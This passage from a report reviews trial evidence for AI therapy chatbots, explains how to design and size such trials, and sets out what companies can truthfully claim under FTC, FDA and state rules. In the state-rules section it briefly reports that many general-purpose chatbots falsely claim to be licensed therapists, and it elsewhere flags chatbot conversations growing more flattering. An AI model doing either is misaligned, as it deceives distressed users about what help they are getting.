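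McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger trial, which compared Limbic Care with a workbook containing the same exercises. People used Limbic Care more but didn't improve faster. A trial of the chatbot Wysa also found no sign of a benefit. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention and Support Tool* reports that depression scores changed by 2.6 points on average, both in NHS patients who used Wysa while waiting for therapy and in those who didn't. That trial randomised only 76 people and lost touch with 30 of them, so it can't rule out a worthwhile effect.

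### What the pooled trials contain

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,301 people. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 (interval 0.17 to 0.62) but barely reduced anxiety (0.03). Although the review came out in November 2026, eight of its ten chatbots selected from prepared replies and only two generated their own. The review does not include the trials of Therabot, ChatMind or Kai.

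This review applies the label "CBT" to very different chatbots. One gave lessons based on CBT and interpersonal therapy to women who had recently given birth. Another taught relaxation, cognitive restructuring and exposure to people with irritable bowel syndrome. A third included gratitude exercises, and the listed contents of a fourth include "random conversations". Yuan and colleagues accept that their result is for whole packages and can't be credited to CBT alone. They also suggest that anxiety may have improved so little because only one of the ten chatbots used exposure.

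The figure of 0.40 may also be too high. When Yuan and colleagues split the trials by technology, the effect on depression was 0.25 for chatbots with prepared replies and 0.27 for generative ones. No average of the two can equal 0.40. The lower figures were apparently calculated by giving large trials more weight, and the small trials in the review tended to find larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The largest trial, with 487 people in Malawi, found an effect of only 0.07 compared with a waiting list.

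The effect also varied oddly by comparator. It was 0.53 against self-help books, 0.19 against waiting lists and 0.09 against usual care, although a book should be harder to beat than a waiting list. This is probably because different trials used different comparators. All five trials with books were small, while the waiting-list trials include the one in Malawi. The average is also a poor guide to how any new chatbot would perform, since the prediction interval runs from a benefit of 1.09 to a disadvantage of 0.30. Yuan and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

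Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) separated the technologies from the outset in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*.

| Outcome | Scripted chatbots | Language-model chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51), eight studies | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55), three studies |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37), eight studies | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76), five studies |

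The averages for language models are higher, but their intervals range from serious harm to a very large benefit. If a company quoted the 0.71 without its interval, readers couldn't see that the estimate is too imprecise to show whether these systems help or harm.

A further meta-analysis of 18 trials, summarised in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, found an effect on depression of 0.26. Chatbots seem to help with depression about as much as unguided web programmes, for which Karyotaki and colleagues found an effect of 0.27. Most of the chatbot evidence comes from scripted systems, so it can't establish how well language models work.

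### Choosing the comparator and the margin

The comparator should match what the company wants to know. Usual care or a questionnaire-only group is enough to test whether people are better off with its ten-minute thought record than without it. To test whether the AI adds anything, the company should give the control group the same thought record as a plain form. To test whether its instructions to the model add anything, it should compare its assistant with the same model without those instructions. An active control reduces the difference between groups, so the trial needs more participants, but it controls for the digital placebo effect.

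Companies may prefer to show that their AI is no worse than an established treatment. Researchers test this with a non-inferiority trial, because no trial can prove that two treatments are exactly equal. They set a margin, the largest disadvantage they would accept, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference between the treatments stays within it.

A wide non-inferiority margin can let an ineffective product pass. Suppose a web programme beats usual care by 0.9 points on the PHQ-9, as unguided programmes did in the 2021 analysis, and a new chatbot has no effect. The chatbot is then 0.9 points worse than the programme. If the company sets the margin at three points and tests 63 people per group, the chatbot will pass about half the time. To show that the chatbot keeps at least half of the programme's benefit, the trial needs a margin of 0.45 points and about 2,800 people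 per group.

Testing the chatbot directly against usual care would often be cheaper, since about 700 people per group are enough to detect a benefit of 0.9 points. If the company still wants to compare the chatbot with an existing treatment, it should add an untreated group, as Shoshani and colleagues did with a waiting list. Without that group, they would not have known that their group therapy had failed to reduce anxiety.

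A claim of non-inferiority without a margin or a confidence interval means very little. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, describes a trial in which Woebot was called non-inferior to a clinician-led CBT group after four weeks. The review found neither an effect size nor a significance test for that comparison.

### How many people a trial needs

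For two groups of equal size, the number of people per group that gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If a company expects its AI to do as well as unguided digital CBT (d = 0.27), it needs about 215 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.1, which might be all that an AI adds to a plain worksheet, takes about 1,570 per group. With 62 per group, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 or more. Here is the same calculation for the trials above.

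| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kai and group therapy | 336 and 331 | 0.22 |
| Therabot and waiting list | 106 and 104 | 0.39 |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | 44 and 60 | 0.56 |
| DBT chatbot and general chatbot | 14 and 13 | 1.1 |

Kuta and colleagues describe their study as a pilot. They planned for an effect of 1.24, which they took from a trial of human therapists, but it was unrealistically large for a difference between two chatbots.

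If 30% of people don't return the final questionnaire, the company has to recruit 307 per group to hear from 215, and even then the people who reply may differ from those who don't. The company can use a smaller sample if its analysis adjusts for each person's starting score. If scores before and after treatment have a correlation of 0.6, it needs replies from about 138 people per group (215 × (1 − 0.6²)) instead of 215.

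### Follow-up, harms and transcripts

Kuta and colleagues measured outcomes after three weeks and Heinz and colleagues after eight. Suhas and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found no substantial effect of chatbots on depression or anxiety at three months. A company testing a single thought record could ask users how they feel immediately afterwards, a week later and after three months. The control group must go without the product for all three months. If people on a waiting list get access after one month, the comparison ends then.

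Researchers should look for harm in both groups, because some people get worse whatever they receive. They can count how many people deteriorate by more than measurement error, how many develop suicidal thoughts and how often staff have to step in. Kuta and colleagues report no adverse events. But only 104 people used a chatbot, so the trial could easily have missed a harm that affects almost 3% of users. For participants who used ChatGPT, the team also relied on ChatGPT's own safety systems. Trials also tend to exclude the people most at risk. Ye and colleagues excluded any student who reported thoughts of self-harm, and the Kai trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts.

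AI therapy can also do harm by leading people not to seek other care they need. The Kai researchers predicted in their registration that users would become less inclined to look for ordinary therapy. That would be a good result for students who have recovered but not for those whose depression is getting worse, so a trial should record who stops looking for help and how they are doing.

If a trial finds no benefit, the company needs transcripts to know why. The AI may have delivered the thought record fully without it helping, or it may have skipped the evidence columns in most sessions, in which case the trial hardly tested a thought record. The company also needs transcripts from the control group. ChatMind and ChatGPT, for example, may have had similar results because solution-focused therapy adds little, because ChatMind didn't deliver it well, or because ChatGPT did much the same things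 unprompted. Scoring both sets of transcripts for how well they delivered solution-focused therapy could have helped rule out some of these explanations.

Poor delivery also makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect. In RESiLIENT, cognitive restructuring had an effect of 0.18 over self-check. A trial needs about 485 people per group to detect an effect of that size. If the AI delivers the exercise to only half of its users and the rest gain nothing, the average effect falls to 0.09, and the trial needs about 1,940 people per group.

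If a trial fails, the company should still keep everyone in the main analysis. Comparing only the well-delivered sessions with the control group could bias the result, because delivery depends partly on the user. Someone who answers each question patiently is more likely to get all seven steps, and may also be less distressed than someone who breaks off halfway. The company should use the transcripts to decide what to fix before the next trial.

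### When the model or the instructions change

A trial tests the version of the AI system that its participants used, which may have been replaced by the time the results are published. Sometimes the version changes during the trial. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, the ChatGPT group started on GPT-4o, but the app switched participants to the smaller GPT-4o mini when they reached their message limit.

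Changing a chatbot's instructions can affect outcomes even when the model stays the same. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) describes a trial of 60 Afghan women assigned to plain GPT-4, to GPT-4 with instructions to be empathetic, non-judgmental and sensitive to trauma, or to a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell significantly more in the group with the supportive instructions than in either of the other groups. The groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a company can't assume that its product will have the same effect after the prompt is rewritten.

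Not every update cancels the earlier evidence. If the new version delivers the same steps equally well to similar users, the old result is still the best available estimate of its effect. How much a company should check depends on what has changed. No study has established where to draw the lines, but these seem reasonable.

| Change | Check before release |
| --- | --- |
| New colours or a corrected typing error | A quick run of the simulated users |
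| New or smaller model, same instructions | Full fidelity audit and safety tests |
| New instructions for a core step | The same, plus a randomised comparison of old and new versions |
| A technique removed or replaced | New trial |
| Staff oversight removed | New trial, with harm as a main outcome |
| Teenagers or people with a diagnosis added | New trial in that group |

A release should not go ahead if an audit finds a large drop in coverage or new dangerous replies, however small the change seemed. If coverage is the same but the conversations have changed a lot, for example by becoming much longer or more flattering, a randomised comparison is worth running.

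A trial has to measure the outcome that the company cares about. Campellone (2025) reports a trial by Woebot's maker that tested generative AI, with guardrails, in a digital mental health programme. It concluded that the programme could use generative AI while maintaining the user experience and users' relationship with the programme. That is useful to know, but users can like two versions equally even if only one relieves their symptoms.

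Several small updates can together do damage that a check of any single update would miss. If each of five updates removes 5% of the remaining benefit, 23% is lost in total (1 − 0.95⁵). A company should therefore compare each new version with the one in the trial, not only with the previous version. The provider may withdraw the model used in the trial, so the company needs to save the trial's transcripts, instructions and simulated conversations while that model is still available.

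## What a deployer can truthfully claim

A company that has run a trial can report who took part, which version they used and how much better they did than the comparison group. Most companies that offer AI exercises have less to report, but they can describe their products truthfully with almost any amount of evidence, provided the wording doesn't imply that there is more.

### How apps have advertised their evidence

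Larsen, Huckvale and colleagues (2019), in *Using science to sell apps*, examined the Google and Apple app store descriptions of 73 highly ranked mental health apps. Of these apps, 47 claimed to be effective, for instance at improving symptoms or helping people manage their condition. Only two apps described any evidence from the app itself. One mentioned a pilot study, and the other reported that users regularly felt better afterwards. Only one app cited a scientific paper, which was about a questionnaire.

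Scientific language was much more common, appearing in 32 of the 73 descriptions. Eight apps used only general terms such as "evidence-based treatment", while 24 named a technique. Larsen and colleagues searched the literature for each technique. The most common technique was CBT for depression or anxiety, which had good support. The second most common was "binaural beats", in which each ear hears a slightly different tone. The researchers found no evidence that binaural beats help with either condition. A third of the 24 apps named at least one technique for which the researchers found no evidence. The researchers didn't check whether the apps delivered the techniques properly, so even an app that named CBT may have contained little of it.

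Other early studies had similar findings. Marshall, Dunstan and Bartik (2019), in *The Digital Psychiatrist*, searched for apps that claimed to treat depression or anxiety and found that 3.41% had research to justify their claims, most of it done by people involved in developing the apps. *Smartphones in mental health* cites a study that found that none of the 25 most popular iPhone apps for anxiety and worry had content consistent with evidence-based treatments.

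These studies predate chatbots built on language models. According to GAO, some companies now report that their chatbots have been tested in randomised trials or are being tested in one, so more of today's products may have evidence of their own.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

The table ranks five claims from weakest to strongest. The sample wordings are for the ten-minute thought record, and their figures are invented.

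| Claim | Evidence needed | Sound wording | False impression it can still leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains exercises drawn from CBT | A published version of the exercise with the same steps | "Includes a thought record, an exercise used in CBT." | It helps as much as a course of CBT |
| Follows a named protocol | The protocol, and an audit of randomly chosen sessions | "We checked 200 sessions in October 2026. The assistant completed all seven steps in 170." | People who get every step feel better |
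| Users improved | Ratings before and after, and the number of people who didn't answer | "Of 1,000 users, 450 rated their sadness twice. Their average fell from 70 to 55. We had no comparison group." | The exercise caused the fall |
| Beat a comparator in a trial | A registered randomised trial of the version on offer | "We tested version 3 with 1,400 adults. After six weeks, depression scores were 0.9 points lower than with usual care, on a scale of 0 to 27." | Everyone gets this benefit, and it lasts |
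| Treats a disorder | Good trials in people with the diagnosis, records of harm, and authorisation where the law requires it | "Authorised by the FDA to treat major depression in adults, on prescription." | It can replace a clinician for someone who is severely ill or suicidal |

Even the first claim is untrue if the model usually writes the balanced thought itself, because users then aren't getting a thought record. The second claim needs a date because an update can change what the model does. The company should also publish the protocol so that outsiders can see the seven steps. The figure it reports has to be the share of complete sessions, not average coverage.

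The third claim ranks above the second because it concerns how people feel, but it is hardly stronger evidence of benefit. Readers will assume that the exercise caused the change, and a sentence saying there was no comparison group may not stop them. A company might do better to use these figures for its own monitoring and leave them out of its advertising.

The fourth claim has to name the comparator and the outcome. Emora Health headlined its blog post about the Limbic study with the claim that AI had "outperformed therapists". That fits the clinicians' ratings, but readers could easily think it means more people recovered with the AI, which the comparison with therapists didn't measure. A fairer headline would be "Clinicians rated single text sessions with AI above those with therapists".

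A company that can truthfully make a stronger claim can't always make the weaker ones. If a trial shows that version 3 of an assistant helps even though it often skips a step in the protocol, the company can claim the benefit but not that the assistant follows the protocol.

### How the FTC reads an advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the American agency that acts against deceptive advertising. Its *Health Products Compliance Guidance* covers health apps as well as supplements. In the guidance, the agency's staff explain how they apply the law, but the guidance itself isn't law.

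The starting point is the "net impression", which is what a reasonable consumer would understand from the whole advertisement, including the product's name and images. The company's intention doesn't matter. If consumers can reasonably understand a phrase in two ways, the company needs evidence for both.

A claim can be deceptive even if most readers understand it correctly. It is enough for a "significant minority" to be misled, and the FTC has accepted figures from 10% to 22%, according to a law firm's summary, King & Spalding's *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore*. A company can test its wording before it publishes anything. Suppose it shows 300 adults a page that describes the thought record as "informed by CBT", and 90 of them conclude that research has shown the exercise to work. It shows another 300 the same page without the phrase, and 30 reach that conclusion. The phrase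 has then misled about 20% of readers:

(90 − 30) / 300 = 20%

Small print is unlikely to solve the problem. The FTC wants disclosures to be hard to miss and easy to understand, and it doesn't accept one that readers have to click a link to find. A disclosure also can't contradict the claim. In its guidance, the FTC says that if an app is advertised as an acne treatment, a statement in equally large print that it is for entertainment only is useless. Similarly, a company that promises relief from depression can't take the promise back by adding that its app isn't a medical treatment. Such disclaimers are common. In the study by Larsen and colleagues, 20 of the 73 apps had a medical disclaimer.

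### Evidence that matches the product

For a claim about a health benefit, the FTC generally expects randomised trials in people, and it never accepts customer surveys as sufficient. In one of its examples, a company accurately reports that more than 75% of customers noticed a better memory after taking a supplement, but this doesn't show that the supplement has any effect. In another, 200 people with osteoarthritis join a randomised trial of a protein shake. Symptoms improve significantly over 90 days in the group that drinks it, but about as much in the placebo group, so the company can't claim the shake treats osteoarthritis.

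The trials also have to fit the product. The FTC tells companies to compare the two on dose, combination of ingredients, how people take the product, outcomes and population. These comparisons overlap with several of the seven premises for transferring evidence from therapy to an AI exercise.

In an FTC example that resembles the therapy case, several good trials show that a plant extract supports the immune system, but nobody knows which of its constituents is responsible. A company makes an extract from the same plant by another method and finds that the new extract has a different chemical profile. The FTC advises the company not to rely on the trials alone. Researchers haven't agreed on therapy's active ingredients either, so a company that turns a six-session course into a ten-minute chat can't be sure it has kept them.

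An official recommendation of a general approach doesn't show that a specific product works. For example, if a company promotes its brain-training programme by accurately quoting a respected medical institution's recommendation of regular mental stimulation, it still has to test the programme itself. Likewise, a health service's recommendation of CBT is not evidence for an AI thought record.

Companies also have to disclose conditions that helped produce a result. If everyone in a weight-loss trial dieted and exercised, the advertisement should make clear that buyers will have to do the same. By that reasoning, a company that quoted the Therabot results would have to mention the staff supervision.

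### The Lumosity case

In 2016 the makers of Lumosity, a brain-training program, agreed to settle FTC charges of deceptive advertising. The FTC said the company had claimed that playing its games for 10 to 15 minutes, three or four times a week, would improve performance at work and school and delay cognitive decline. It said the company also claimed that the games reduced impairments caused by conditions such as stroke, and that scientific studies proved all these benefits. The company paid $2 million of a $50 million judgment, most of which the FTC suspended because of the company's finances. The court order also requires the company to have good scientific evidence before it makes such claims again.

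The case was settled, so no court ruled on the science, but it shows what the FTC objects to. Games can make people better at tasks that resemble the games without helping them at work. In a similar example from the agency's guidance, a company describes its software as "clinically proven to improve memory" after a trial with three laboratory tasks. The tasks tested only working memory, which has little to do with everyday tasks such as remembering where you left your keys.

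An AI company would make the same mistake if it treated better CBT skills, like those of the Japanese university students, as evidence of less depression.

The FTC has recently become more lenient about AI in some respects. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that the agency set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service whose customers could use it to generate false reviews. That case concerned what customers might do with a tool, whereas a therapy company is responsible for its own advertising. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reports that the FTC still brings cases over deceptive claims about AI.

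### Four phrases and how to replace them

"Evidence-based" doesn't specify what the evidence is for. It could be CBT, thought records in general or the company's own product. The FTC discusses a sports drink advertised with a "clinically tested ingredient", and considers that this phrase implies both that the tests found a benefit and that the drink will provide it. A company that offers "an evidence-based exercise for low mood" gives the same impression about its assistant. It could instead write:

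"This is a thought record, an exercise used in CBT. Courses of CBT have helped many people with depression. Nobody has tested this ten-minute version yet."

The middle sentence gives people an honest reason to try the exercise. Without the last sentence, it would be another way of implying that the evidence for the therapy applies to the exercise when AI delivers it.

"Informed by CBT" is more modest, but it is so loose that almost any supportive chatbot could use it. The GUIDE researchers used nearly the same phrase for exercises that their system designed afresh for each user. The FTC warns that words such as "may" and "helps" are too vague to correct a misleading impression. "Informed by" isn't on its list, but it probably does no better. The company can replace it with the name of the exercise and an account of where the steps came from:

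"Two clinical psychologists adapted the steps of this thought record from an NHS worksheet. AI writes the questions as you go."

"Clinically validated" can mean that the company uses a questionnaire researchers have validated, that clinicians have approved the content, or that a trial has found a benefit. A user deciding whether to try the exercise will probably assume the last of these. Researchers can also use "validated" loosely, as the GUIDE team did when they called their control programme "empirically validated".

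Suppose the company writes "Clinically validated: 82% feel better" because 370 of the 450 people who rated their sadness twice gave a lower rating the second time. Since 1,000 people started, it knows of an improvement in only 37% of them. No clinician assessed anyone, so "clinically" is wrong as well. An accurate version would be:

"Of 1,000 people who started, 450 rated their sadness again at the end, and 370 of those rated it lower. We don't know how they would have felt without the exercise."

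This version is much less attractive, which is a good reason to run a trial.

"Gold standard" can describe CBT as a leading treatment or randomised trials as the best way to test one. When a company uses it for an untested exercise, the product has neither. The phrase is risky even after a successful trial. Jacobson's comparison of Therabot to "gold-standard cognitive therapy" went beyond his trial, which had no therapist group. For a single exercise, "gold-standard CBT in your pocket" can't be repaired with a qualifier. The company has to describe something smaller:

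"A ten-minute self-help exercise run by AI. It isn't a course of CBT, and no therapist reads your answers."

### The FDA's line between wellness and treatment

In the United States, a company's claims also help determine whether the FDA regulates its product as a medical device. Under its *General Wellness* guidance (2026), the FDA doesn't intend to examine low-risk products meant only for general wellness. A claim that a product helps people relax or manage stress counts as general wellness, but a claim that it helps treat an anxiety disorder doesn't.

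Some claims between the two are allowed. For example, a company may advertise an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise, "which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety". The link between the lifestyle choice and the condition has to be generally accepted. A company probably could not use this wording for a thought record, which is more a therapy technique than a lifestyle choice.

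Whether a chatbot is low-risk is less clear. The FDA asks whether a product is invasive, implanted or based on a technology, such as lasers, that might endanger people without specific controls. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker from the app company Veisund, points out that the guidance doesn't mention AI. A model that misses a mention of suicide can endanger someone, but the guidance doesn't explain how to assess that danger.

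The law firm Venable (2025) summarises the FDA's position as three tiers. General wellness apps, such as those that offer motivational tips, aren't medical devices. For low-risk apps that teach skills for anxiety, the FDA may choose not to enforce its requirements. An app that treats a diagnosed psychiatric disorder needs review before it goes on sale. The thought record probably belongs in one of the first two tiers if the company offers it for everyday worries, but it moves to the third if the company claims it treats depression.

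The FDA says explicitly that a product's place in the wellness tier isn't evidence that it works. The FTC applies the same basic standard of evidence to every health claim, regardless of the product's FDA category. The FDA may therefore accept "helps you manage stress" as a wellness claim, but the FTC may still require a trial to support it. Companies that soften their wording to avoid device regulation can easily overlook this.

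### What the FDA's advisers asked for

In November 2025 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers about mental health devices that use generative AI. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers doubted that a waiting list was the ideal comparator. They thought a device that operated without a clinician might need a trial showing that it did as well as one with human involvement. They were more comfortable with the chatbot's use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression.

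The committee also discussed what the label should contain and listed the intended use and its limits, warnings about overuse, crisis information, the source of the study data and how the company had demonstrated effectiveness. Several members thought information about the underlying model could help too. A wellness company doesn't have to follow this list, but most of it would fit on one screen before the exercise starts.

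Speakers at the public hearing disagreed about the line between wellness and treatment. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI defended the company's app Ash as a low-risk wellness product for stress and relationship problems. He argued that people turn to AI because they can't get the help they need, and that existing rules already cover the main risks. He added that Ash repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them and that they should combine it with professional care.

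Diana Zuckerman, of the National Center for Health Research, replied that the categories overlap and that vulnerable people can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Disclosures alone can't easily address this concern. Users who turned to an app because they had no professional care can't use it alongside such care, and labeling an app for everyday stress doesn't prevent seriously ill people from using it. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) acknowledges that people confuse wellness apps with medical devices. A wellness label is therefore more credible if the company also tests how its assistant responds to people who are seriously ill.

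### Where the FDA stands at the end of 2026

According to GAO, the FDA hadn't authorised any chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026, so no company can truthfully use the last wording in the table of claims for an AI chatbot. The FDA has authorised some digital treatments for psychiatric conditions, but they don't use AI to hold a conversation. In September, Moen counted 1,614 authorisations on the agency's list of devices that use AI, and none was a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

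The rules may change. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, and patients, health care providers and companies sent hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The agency also plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments, but Moen found it listed among documents "under construction", with no publication date.

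GAO also reports that two companies have advertised an FDA designation that allows faster review of their chatbots for narrow medical uses. The claim is accurate, but the designation doesn't guarantee that the FDA will authorise the product. Many readers won't know this, so a fair advertisement would add, right beside the claim, "The FDA has not authorised this product."

### State, EU and UK rules

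Several American states restrict what a company can offer or what it can call its product. The table shows four of these laws, as summarised in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026).

| State | What the law restricts | Maximum penalty per violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | Offering therapy through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | $10,000 |
| Nevada | Stating or implying that an AI system is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor; also offering one programmed to provide professional mental health care | $15,000 |
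| Tennessee | Advertising that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |
| Utah | Selling users' health information or what they type; the chatbot must also disclose that it is AI | $2,500 |

In 2026, Rhode Island and Vermont passed laws similar to the Illinois one. Counts of these laws vary. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Colorado and Maine but omits Utah, which allows and regulates mental health chatbots. Moen included only laws whose official text was available. A company therefore needs to check the current law in each state where it has users.

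Careful advertising may be enough to comply with the law in Tennessee, but not in Illinois or Nevada, where the law also restricts the service itself. A company that delivers therapy through AI can't avoid those restrictions by calling the service coaching. Whether a single thought record counts as therapy is a question for a lawyer in that state.

The company also has to check the claims its model generates. If a user asks, "Are you a real therapist?" and the model answers yes, the company may be in trouble even if its website is accurate. At the FDA's meeting, two researchers reported that many general-purpose chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. The company can add this question and "Has this been proven to work?" to the simulated conversations it runs after every update. The answer to the second question should match the claims on its website.

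The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 makes a similar distinction. Software intended to treat or alleviate a disease is a medical device, while software intended for lifestyle and well-being isn't. The regulation also prohibits advertising that gives a false impression of what a device can do. In Britain, the advertising industry's code requires evidence for objective health claims, including trials in people where relevant. In Europe as in the United States, the claim "relieves depression" therefore needs far more support than the claim "includes a thought record".

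### Whether careful wording puts people off

Someone who reads that nobody has tested an exercise may decide not to try it. That would be a loss, because the exercise takes little time or effort and probably helps some people. Hope may also be part of how therapy works, so a company that dwells on its doubts could make the exercise less helpful to those who do try it.

*Misguided*, by industry lawyers at Kelley Drye, argues that the FTC used to define good evidence flexibly but has tried to impose a drug-level standard of proof on products that aren't drugs. A trial with hundreds of people is a heavy burden for a small company with a free worksheet.

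The FTC accepts part of this argument. When it decides how much evidence a claim needs, it considers the cost of research and the value of a truthful claim, so that useful information isn't lost. But it also considers that if the claim is false, people may pay for something that doesn't work or go without a treatment that would have helped them more.

An invented example shows how these effects can compete. Suppose 100,000 people see an offer of the thought record. With confident wording, 20,000 try it, and with careful wording, 15,000 do. If the exercise lowers PHQ-9 scores by an average of 0.2 points, the careful wording costs 5,000 people that benefit:

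5,000 × 0.2 = 1,000 points in total

Now suppose the confident wording leads 400 of its 20,000 users to put off treatment that would have lowered their scores by a further three points:

400 × 3 = 1,200 points in total

The two losses are nearly equal here, so a small change in any of the numbers could reverse the result. The company can randomly assign people to one wording or the other. It can then compare how many accept the offer, how many believe research has proved the exercise works, and how many look for other help over the next few months.

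The company could add that "in a Japanese trial, a six-week app course in a similar skill slightly reduced mild depression", as long as it makes clear that its own exercise is different and much shorter. This gives readers a reason to try the exercise and a fair idea of how much to expect.

The conflict is smallest inside the conversation, because the assistant can offer an exercise without promising a result. It can ask the man whose friend hasn't replied, "Would you like to look at the evidence for that thought? It takes about ten minutes." Companies need to be stricter about their claims on the page where they sell subscriptions, since people use those claims to decide whether to pay. They should be strictest when a user writes that he has felt hopeless for months. They should tell him that other treatments have much better evidence, even if he then declines the exercise.
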